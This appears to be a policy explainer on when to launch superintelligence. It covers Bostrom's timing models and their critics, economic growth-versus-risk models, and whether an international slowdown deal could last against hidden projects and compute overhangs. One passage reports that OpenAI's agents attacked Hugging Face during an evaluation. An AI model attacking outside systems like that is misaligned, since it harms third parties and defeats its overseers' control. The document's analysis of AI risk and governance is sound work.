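He begins with a discount rate of 3% a year, which means people value a year of life 23 years from now about half as much as one today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing, so people have less to gain from a launch and should wait longer.

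He next assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people want an earlier launch. Further improvements matter less and less. Once life after the launch is much more valuable than life before it, people mainly want to live to see it, and making it a thousand times better doesn't change the best way to do that.

The last change makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Ten more years would mean more to someone who expected to live to 30 than to someone who expected to live to 1,390. Bostrom uses studies in health economics to set the value of *x* years proportional to *x*<sup>0.74</sup>, after allowing for discounting and quality. Doubling a lifespan then raises its value by about 67%. People who value years this way are more cautious about gambling with the ones they already have.

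| Starting risk and yearly fall | Safety progress only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
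| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, falling 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never launching | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |

The last row follows from the paper's formulas but does not appear in the paper. The 97% threshold holds only if people value a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year. An ordinary discount rate cuts the threshold by more than half.

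These changes move the best wait by a few years at most when research lowers the risk by 10% or more a year, but they can move it by decades when research lowers the risk by only 1% a year. The model is therefore least reliable for people who think the risk is high and that alignment research will lower it slowly.

A launch at the best time can still be very dangerous. With all three changes, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year would still be about 21% at launch, and one that falls by 1% a year would be 48%.

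### Giving priority to the worse off

So far, the model treats everyone as an average person. But an 85-year-old with heart disease can't wait ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old probably can. Someone who is poor or in constant pain also has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

Some ethical views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that such views usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor would gain the most from it. He doesn't calculate how much earlier.

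This depends on whether old people count as worse off. They do if what matters is how many years they have left. But someone might think that 70 years is a full life and that living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, since a failed launch would deny them the rest of their 70 years. Bostrom accepts that the best delay would be significantly longer on this view.

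He rejects the view because he thinks illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure, are the main reasons extra years seem less valuable in old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that they would want an early launch, because people who won't give up more than a month for better health may not want to risk all their remaining months at once.

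People also care about their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and children may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Fast to capability, then a short pause

In reality, nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, and safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until developers have an AI capable enough to launch and a deliberate pause after that.

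He supposes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before such an AI exists. Once researchers can study the AI and use its help, he supposes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that. At the 5% rate, a risk of 50% at the start of the pause would fall to about 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years.

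The table gives his best pauses at the lower rates. The starting risk is the risk of a launch today, before any safety progress.

| Time until the AI exists | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
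| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

If people could also speed up development before the pause, they often should, because the fastest safety progress begins only when the AI exists. If the AI is five years away and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The launch would then come 3.7 years before the AI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, however, it is better not to hurry.

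Greenblatt and Larsen also recommend a late pause, for similar reasons. But the case for a short pause is weaker than it looks from the table. The figures of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep coming up because Bostrom assumed that safety progress would slow down at those points. If fast progress lasted five years after the AI was built instead of about one, the best pause would often be longer.

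The model also assumes that an AI that could kill everyone if launched does no harm while researchers study it. This assumption is optimistic, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The danger of studying such an AI could justify a shorter pause, or not building it until researchers could contain it.

A company or government that follows the advice also has to be able to stop. If its rivals speed up too, it may reach the point where it planned to pause with several of them close behind and no time to slow down. Speeding up without pausing gives up both the years of safety progress before the AI exists and the faster progress possible afterwards.

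Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the AI is. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and an AI with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. Deciding after each test whether to launch is then better than fixing a date beforehand. If the AI exists now and safety progress follows the lower rates, the average wait ranges from 1.4 years if the starting risk is really 1% to 8.9 years if it is 99%. If all seven of his starting risks are equally likely, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With other rates of progress, testing sometimes leads to an earlier launch, because people don't wait as long to launch systems that keep passing.

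The benefit is modest because a single test provides little information. An AI with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Testing also doesn't help if the people in charge intend to launch regardless of the result.

### How a pause could do harm

All these results assume that someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that a real pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early and nothing seemed to happen, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Poor rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork, and developers might move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If governments exempted military projects, more of the work might become secret and focused on weapons. A compute overhang could also build up.

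He also worries that a pause might never end. People in power are rarely very old or seriously ill, so they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. After those decades, new leaders will have the same reason to wait.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to delay its own work. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but it would be more likely to last too long. An effective worldwide ban would be the hardest to end, because development would have stopped everywhere. As a compromise, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

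His warnings apply to different kinds of pause, so the risks can't all be added together. For example, a pause that developers can easily escape is unlikely to become a permanent ban. He also gives no probabilities, so a government can use his list to see what to guard against but not to decide how much shorter a pause should be. He adds that a campaign for a pause could have benefits even if it fails, such as more money for safety research.

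### Would superintelligence make people live much longer?

Several critics doubt this assumption, and one calls the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Raising the figure has little effect on the best wait. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's first timing formula gives a best wait of eight months. If people never died after a successful launch, the formula would give five months.

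The best wait is longer if people would live fewer years after the launch. It would be about 2.5 years if they lived another 200 years, just over five if they lived another 100, and nearly 11 if they lived another 60. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence doing much more than curing today's main diseases.

Critics also object that people might live longer without superintelligence. Medicine could slow ageing, perhaps with help from narrower AI, or people could use cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that someone will revive them. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay. Suppose a launchable AI existed today and medicine immediately raised life expectancy to 1,400 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 at his usual discount rate, or to nearly 15 at half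 that rate. With a starting risk of 80%, it would rise from 6.3 years to 18 or 34, respectively.

People could begin the delay before the treatments arrived. If they were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could delay the launch for 50 years and expect fewer deaths in that time than ten years would bring at today's rates. A government that wanted a halt of decades could therefore greatly reduce the number of deaths during it by investing heavily in research on ageing.

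A critic complains that Bostrom treats a longevity breakthrough as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. That seems fair, since a good chance of longer lives by mid-century would change his main results. Bostrom does say that a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, and that clinical trials and the slow spread of new treatments would keep deaths from falling quickly. Someone replying in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that cryonics may already work but is unlikely to save many people soon because almost nobody uses it.

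The model includes only a good outcome and extinction, but others point out that a launch could have results worse than death. For example, a small group that kept control of the superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a launch had a 90% chance of killing everyone, a 5% chance of giving people very good lives and a 5% chance of giving them equally bad lives of the same length. The good and bad outcomes would cancel out, and launching would be worse than never launching, even though the risk of death was below 97%.

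### Do only existing people count?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, makes the harshest criticism of the paper. He compares its person-affecting view to the reasoning of someone who would kill anybody to avoid dying. If every earlier generation had followed it, he argues, they would have bet everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He also thinks the ethical assumption determines the answer before any mathematics is done, and that the paper should have said so much more clearly.

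Bostrom replies that he is studying one part of ethics at a time. He suggests that the person-affecting view might be one group in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. His earlier work mostly took the opposite view, which counts all future people, and he points out that governments are even further from acting on that view.

Habryka and Bostrom also disagree about how much governments care about future generations. Habryka points out that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all existing people lived happily until they died. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change, and leave large debts to later generations.

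Both can be right, because people may care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care enough to reject a gamble with human extinction. In the same discussion, a commenter assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this lengthened the wait from 8 months to 11 years. The wait can grow this much because life expectancy falls only slowly as the wait gets longer, so even a weak concern for anything else can outweigh the benefit of launching at the time that maximizes life expectancy.

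### Do people want the most expected years?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that a count of healthy years leaves out some of what people want. They may want their children to have happy lives, want the world to continue after them, or want to live in a world they understand. Another critic adds that many people find the idea of living for centuries repellent.

Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes. He sets concern for parents against concern for children, and suggests that AI could help people understand the world better. He thinks the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to reduce the risk of extinction. That makes the paper easier to write but leaves out one of the strongest reasons existing people have for waiting.

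Even people who want only a long life may not want to maximise its average length. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so his model values each extra year less than the one before. But this adjustment is mild. Without discounting, it still implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying now and living another 102 years or more. Many people would probably refuse, and if so, the best wait is longer than his tables show.

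Kulveit also thinks the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's wishes and puts the decision in the hands of a planner. Bostrom replies that the patient still decides and the analysis only informs the choice. But a patient who refuses an operation doesn't stop anyone else from having one, whereas nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. A dying person who wanted to take the risk and a young parent who didn't would both be subject to the same decision.

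## The cost of delay under other assumptions

Bostrom's 2026 paper favours short waits largely because it counts only people who are already alive. An essay he wrote in 2003 shows roughly how the answer would change if future generations counted too.

### If all future lives count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion lives. The number would be far larger if people could also live as computer simulations.

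Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed. A delay loses only the years people spend waiting, whereas an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) loses everything that would have followed. Suppose the future would last a billion years, all equally good. Waiting ten million years would lose 1% of its value, which is as much as lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

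On the same assumptions, a ten-year slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one in 100 million. That effect is too small to measure, so in practice someone with this view should keep waiting for as long as waiting reduces the risk at all.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a life is worth no less because many others exist, and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one now. Bostrom thinks it still holds if the last two assumptions are somewhat weaker. It fails under the person-affecting view, and he wrote in 2003 that people who accept that view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe.

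### How long humanity would last

Some critics doubt that humanity will ever settle other stars. If it never does, far fewer people will live in the future, but the comparison will hardly change, because it depends on how long humanity lasts rather than on how many people live at once. Earth alone should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth millions of years of delay.

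A better objection is that humanity may not last nearly that long, even if AI goes well. According to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, preventing one catastrophe gains much less if the risk of others stays high in every later century. If that risk is 20% a century, humanity lasts five more centuries on average, so making the first catastrophe one percentage point less likely gains only about five years.

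| Later risk per century | Average length of the future | Worth of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million years | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's figure is therefore right only if the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk falls almost to zero and stays there. An aligned superintelligence might bring that about by preventing wars and pandemics, but that is a strong assumption. The objection still doesn't count against a slowdown of ordinary length. Even if the later risk stayed at 20% a century, a ten-year slowdown that cut the risk from AI from 20% to 5% would add 75 years to humanity's expected future.

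Belief in a time of perils can also be a reason to go faster. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be best because it gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether the main danger comes from the years before superintelligence or from building it.

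Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that the argument implies people today should accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in existential risk, and they think no democratic government could base its policy on that. They reach a similar practical conclusion without this argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

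### Other disasters while waiting

Even someone who gives the future enormous weight shouldn't wait forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. The risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic builds up every year that people remain vulnerable to it, while the risk from launching a superintelligence comes mostly at the launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but it also prolongs exposure to the other risks, which a successful launch might greatly reduce.

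One simple model, posted on an online forum, treats the best launch date as the one that gives humanity the highest chance of surviving both. This is the earlier stopping rule with other disasters in place of ordinary deaths. If *b* is the yearly background risk and *p* is the launch risk, which falls at a rate *r*, people should launch when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/*r*. As an illustration, suppose the launch risk starts at 20%:

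| Yearly cost of waiting | Risk halves every 2 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% background risk | 19 years | 41 years | 71 years | 122 years |
| 0.1% background risk | 12 years | 24 years | 38 years | 57 years |
| 1% background risk | 5.7 years | 7.9 years | 6.7 years | No wait |
| 2.5% ordinary mortality | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | No wait | No wait |

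If the risk from AI halves every five years, the best wait is about 24 years when the harm from delay is a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and 1.9 years when it is ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year. Two people who agree on every forecast about alignment could therefore differ by a factor of twelve on how long to wait, because one counts individual deaths and the other counts only the end of humanity.

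They would also react differently to bad news about alignment research. Slower research lengthens the best wait when the background risk is 0.1%, but when the harm from delay is ordinary mortality, waiting becomes pointless once research is slow enough.

The exact length of the delay matters less than it appears from the table. In the 24-year case, launching immediately gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving, waiting ten years gives 94%, waiting 24 years gives 97%, and waiting 40 years gives 96%. Waiting a decade therefore provides most of the benefit, and waiting 16 years too long lowers the chance of survival by only about one percentage point. But during a 24-year wait, about 17% of the people alive at the start would die at today's death rate.

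Scott Alexander informally weighs the same trade-off in Astral Codex Ten and expects the falling risk from AI and the rising risk from everything else to meet after "decades and not centuries". The table supports this for background risks around 0.1%, but not for much lower ones if research is slow. Ending the delay when the two total risks are equal would also be slightly too early. In the 24-year case, they meet after about 18 years, when another year of waiting still lowers the launch risk by more than it adds to the background risk.

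Nobody knows the true background risk, and AI could change it. Stronger AI might help someone design a bioweapon, in which case the 1% row would be closer to the truth. Alexander hopes that aligned AI systems would reduce the danger once they controlled nuclear weapons, so waiting after a handover would be much less dangerous than waiting before it. In the table, a tenfold fall in background risk lengthens the 24-year wait to 41 years. The table leaves out the possibility that an agreement fails or a hidden project overtakes everyone, which would shorten many of these waits.

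### Growth against existential risk

Jones has also studied what people lose by delaying economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. He admits that he made up the risk. People decide how long to run the AI, and for simplicity all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. They should keep going while

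*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, roughly six times what an average person consumes, so *v* is about 6. At a 1% risk, another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption and gains 10%. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10. At a 2% risk the cost is already 12%, so they should never start.

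How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for the benefit *u* that people get from consuming *c*, with today's consumption set to 1:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>/(1 − *γ*)

Here *ū* is a constant that makes *v* equal 6 today, and a higher *γ* means extra consumption loses value faster. When *γ* is 1, a logarithm replaces the formula's last term, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to *v*, without limit. When *γ* is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*, so even infinite consumption could raise *v* only from 6 to 7, which isn't worth much risk of losing the 6 that people already have.

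| *γ* | How long to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

In Jones's second model, people choose whether to adopt AI permanently or never adopt it, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, depending on whether AI brings 10% growth or infinite consumption, and whether it also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

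| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If *γ* is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, and a large literature in economics focuses on values above 1. When *γ* is 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both keep people alive, while each extra dollar does less good than the last.

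Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce deaths. If AI halves deaths, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the model then includes longer lives for a vast number of future people. This result can be reconciled with *Astronomical Waste* because Jones's model doesn't let people wait and adopt safer AI later. If people can wait, a ten-year delay postpones the longer lives by only ten years, while extinction would lose them all.

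Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk as far as it can, and only then apply his limits. The limits still give a rough minimum wait. If a 20% risk halves every five years, it takes about 10 years to fall to 4.9% and 17 years to fall to 1.9%. If AI would also halve the death rate, 20% is already below the limit, so adopting AI immediately is better than never adopting it, though waiting could still be better than either. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks it is worse should accept less risk and wait longer.

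*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the first model and lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. It considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increases welfare only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either people discount the future little or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, it adds about 3% to the value of the future. In the other cases, it reduces welfare because growth comes later. The post also estimates the best length for a pause, but its author later found an error in the code, so those estimates aren't reliable.

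These models probably exaggerate the cost of a short delay because they assume that AI speeds up growth at once. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated nearly all the "weak links", the tasks that hold the rest back. The dangers could come earlier, since an AI that was superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system. A slowdown of a few years might therefore postpone little of the growth and still give people time to prepare.

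### The price of a slowdown in ordinary policy

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that money could eliminate up to half of that risk. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. It rises to 29.5% if future generations count for about twice as much as the remaining lives of people today. When he varies the assumptions, the average best budget is 8.1%, but in a third of his simulations it is zero, because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

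A slowdown is another way of paying for safety, so the same prices apply. At $10 million a life, a slowdown that cost every American 5% of average output for ten years (about $42,500 in total) would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by more than 0.4 percentage points. Missed cures could do much more harm than missed income. If faster AI would have halved the world's death rate immediately, waiting ten years would leave the average person's risk of dying in that time nearly four percentage points higher. A slowdown that let people keep using AI for medicine would avoid some of that harm, which is one advantage of Plan A.

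### Being unsure which view is right

Many people care about both their own generation and humanity's future but don't know how to weigh the two. Multiplying the value at stake under each view by the chance that the view is correct doesn't help much, because the number of possible future lives is so large that even a 1% chance that they all count equally would determine the result.

Another approach gives each view a fixed share of influence, as in Bostrom's moral parliament. The table below averages the chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch with the chance that humanity does. It is only an illustration, using a launch risk that starts at 20% and halves every five years, and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

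| Weight on people alive today | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | If 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 90% | 2.6 years | 10.4 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 17 years | 21 years |
| 0% | 24 years | 24 years |

Someone who gives the two equal weight would wait about 7 or 14 years, depending on the death rate. The 14-year figure is more realistic for a wait of this length because it uses today's actual death rate, shown in the right-hand column. At that rate, the two extremes are 14 years apart, so the choice between ethical views matters less than it first appears. Research on ageing would narrow the gap further.

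Most voters and governments hold neither view. British and American officials often discount future benefits by 2–4% a year. At 3%, a benefit 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of the same benefit today. Bostrom says in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that governments also care relatively little about people in other countries, whereas his models count everyone alive equally.

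A government that cares mainly about its own survival may accept far more risk than would be best for humanity. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk to humanity is 0.1% a year, then in the forum model it is best to launch once the launch risk reaches about 1%. A government that believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch at about 9%. A new safety method that cut the launch risk from 20% to 8% could then lead that government to launch immediately instead of waiting.

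## How long a slowdown could be kept up

Bostrom's models assume that people can wait as long as they think best. A real slowdown might end before they are ready, because the agreement weakens, a hidden project overtakes the open ones, or building dangerous AI becomes too cheap to control. A compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that had built up during the slowdown, would then speed up the race that followed.

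### How soon a deal might fail

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance, with wide error bars, that a deal would collapse or seriously weaken within five years. He considers the two outcomes about equally likely.

If, for illustration, the risk of decline were the same every year, it would be 8–10% annually, and the chance of decline would reach 58–64% within ten years and 88–92% within 25. The deal would have even odds of failing within seven or eight years. For a thirty-year halt to have even odds of lasting, the annual risk would have to be only about 2.3%.

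The yearly risk of failure might fall with time as inspectors got better at their work and officials and companies got used to the rules. It could also fall because fragile deals would tend to fail early. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be fragile, with a 15% chance of failing each year, or sturdy, with a 3% chance. It would then have about a 35% chance of failing within five years, in line with Lifland's lower figure. A deal that survived those years would probably be sturdy, so the chance of failure within 25 years would be 76%, instead of the 88% expected if the yearly risk stayed constant.

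The risk of a deal collapsing might also rise over time. A ten-year deal has to survive at least two American presidential elections, and a 25-year deal at least six. Voters who had never seen an AI disaster might decide there was nothing to fear, and more companies and countries might acquire the chips and knowledge to start racing.

### What nuclear treaties suggest

Astral Codex Ten calls arms control the clearest precedent. Four well-known agreements worked for very different lengths of time:

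| Agreement | Took effect | Stopped working | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | June 1988 | August 2019, after the US withdrew | 31 |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | December 1994 | December 2009, when it expired | 15 |
| New START, its successor | February 2011 | February 2023, when Russia suspended it | 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | May 2018, when the US withdrew | 2.3 |

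New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, formally expired on 5 February 2026, as the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, had said it would. By then it had been a "hollow shell" for three years, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), another think tank. The INF Treaty had also weakened before it ended. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*, Russia had tested a banned missile and begun producing and deploying it by the time the United States pulled out. PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* reports that Russia later dropped the limits it had been keeping voluntarily.

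Three of the four agreements broke down over about 60 combined years of operation, a failure rate of about 5% a year. Lifland's estimate implies a rate nearly twice as high. Four treaties are far too few to establish a rate, and the figure depends heavily on which treaties are included. Adding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, would roughly halve it.

Arms control as a whole has lasted much longer than most of its treaties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) points out that it survived every crisis and change of leadership for more than five decades, partly because new treaties replaced old ones. Replacements are hard to arrange. The Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* notes that New START was difficult to negotiate in about a year, even though both sides wanted it and could build on START I. Brooks's *The End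 of Arms Control?* (2020) predicted that New START would probably expire without a replacement, because the two countries mistrusted each other and disagreed about what a new treaty should cover. Despite this warning, it expired without one six years later.

Fourteen months passed between the end of START I and the start of New START, without a disaster. A gap that long in an AI deal could be fatal, because an intelligence explosion might take a year or less. Cheating would also be more tempting, because a few months of secret AI progress might matter, while a hundred hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country already facing 1,550. On the other hand, governments that agree to slow AI down may fear the technology even in their own hands. Lifland's higher rate still seems reasonable for a deal's first decade.

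How long the deal lasted would depend partly on how governments settled disputes. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no procedure for settling them. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replies that they debated how much structure to include and would accept a better design, but that even this arrangement is better than no deal. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't address the worry that the deal won't last.

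### Hidden projects

A country that wanted to cheat would first have to hide some chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so Astral Codex Ten considers new chips easy to control. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant generates, and inspectors would trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of chips this way. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

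These figures depend on access to company records and on inspections. Researchers using public information find far less. The dataset used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. The largest sites should become easier to spot because, if past trends continue, the leading one would need two million chips and nine gigawatts of power by 2030. But developers who can't get enough power at one site may spread a training run over several.

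In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a hidden project would need more than ten years to do what the open projects were about to do in one, mostly because it has much less computing power. In the branch about a secret Chinese project, that project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research, so the hidden project has about one two-hundredth as much computing power for research as everyone else combined.

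The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. As a rough check, this rule implies that the hidden project would be about 40 times slower, so one year of progress would take it 40 years. It could save much of that time by copying published methods, which may be why the AI Futures Project's own estimate is closer to one decade than four. If ten times as many chips escaped, the same progress would take about eight years by this rule, even without copying.

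The scenario predicts that by 2040, lie detectors and better verification will make everyone very confident that no hidden project exists. It also predicts, with less confidence, that someone would probably discover a project of this size even without these tools.

A country might also cheat inside a data centre it had declared. One commenter on the plan argues that governments rarely break agreements openly and prefer cheating that they can deny and that is too small to provoke retaliation. Russia's missile tests fit this pattern. The commenter points out that the plan specifies how much computing power inspectors could verify, but not how much forbidden research a developer could hide in the data the inspectors monitor.

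### Cheaper ways to build dangerous AI

A hidden project that is too small to matter in 2030 may be large enough in 2040. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor *g* each year, a project with 1/*K* of the chips now needed will have enough after

*t* = ln *K* / ln *g* years

| Yearly improvement in methods | Project with 1/100 of the chips | Project with 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
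| 3 times | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 times | 7 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 23 years |
| 1.3 times | 18 years | 35 years |

The top row matches the recent rate that MIRI uses. Small projects would have more time if many of the new methods worked only with huge amounts of computing power, and less if better chips also reached the open market.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worries about a new kind of AI that researchers could develop on small models and publish. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. A deal between two governments could do little to stop them.

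Under Plan A, regulators steer companies towards methods that need a lot of computing power. Publishing all research also reduces the incentive to look for new methods, because rivals can use them too. One of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown in this research has to come from regulation rather than openness. Hidden projects can also use every discovery that is published.

Some critics in the AI Futures Project's discussion would instead restrict sharing of AI research, as the United States did with military radar. Another participant objects that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's labs, both governments would learn of any very efficient method. Each could then use it secretly on a few chips, so the deal would hold only if both were too afraid of the AI to run it. Kokotajlo adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI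 was safe. Neither approach looks dependable for several decades, which supports MIRI's case for restricting the research itself.

### A faster race after a failed deal

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has calculated how much computing power could speed up an intelligence explosion if Plan A collapsed. Under the plan, computing power multiplies by about 5 each year from 2030 to 2033, and by about 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040.

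Three years of growth at 0.7 powers of ten a year give a roughly hundredfold increase by the start of 2033. Another year at that rate and six at about 0.2 powers of ten a year bring the total increase to about 10,000-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, it would be 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and about 600 times faster (5⁴) in 2040.

The next table shows what would happen to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The last two columns use smaller speed-ups to show how much the results depend on the AI Futures Project's estimate.

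| Deal fails in | Computing power | 5 times faster per tenfold increase | 3 times faster | 2 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times as much | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | 14 hours | 4.5 days | 3 weeks |

The fourteen-hour figure is hard to believe, because some experiments take time no matter how many chips a developer has, and an estimate for a tenfold increase may not hold for a 10,000-fold one. But even in the most cautious column, a year shrinks to three weeks, which leaves very little time to negotiate another deal.

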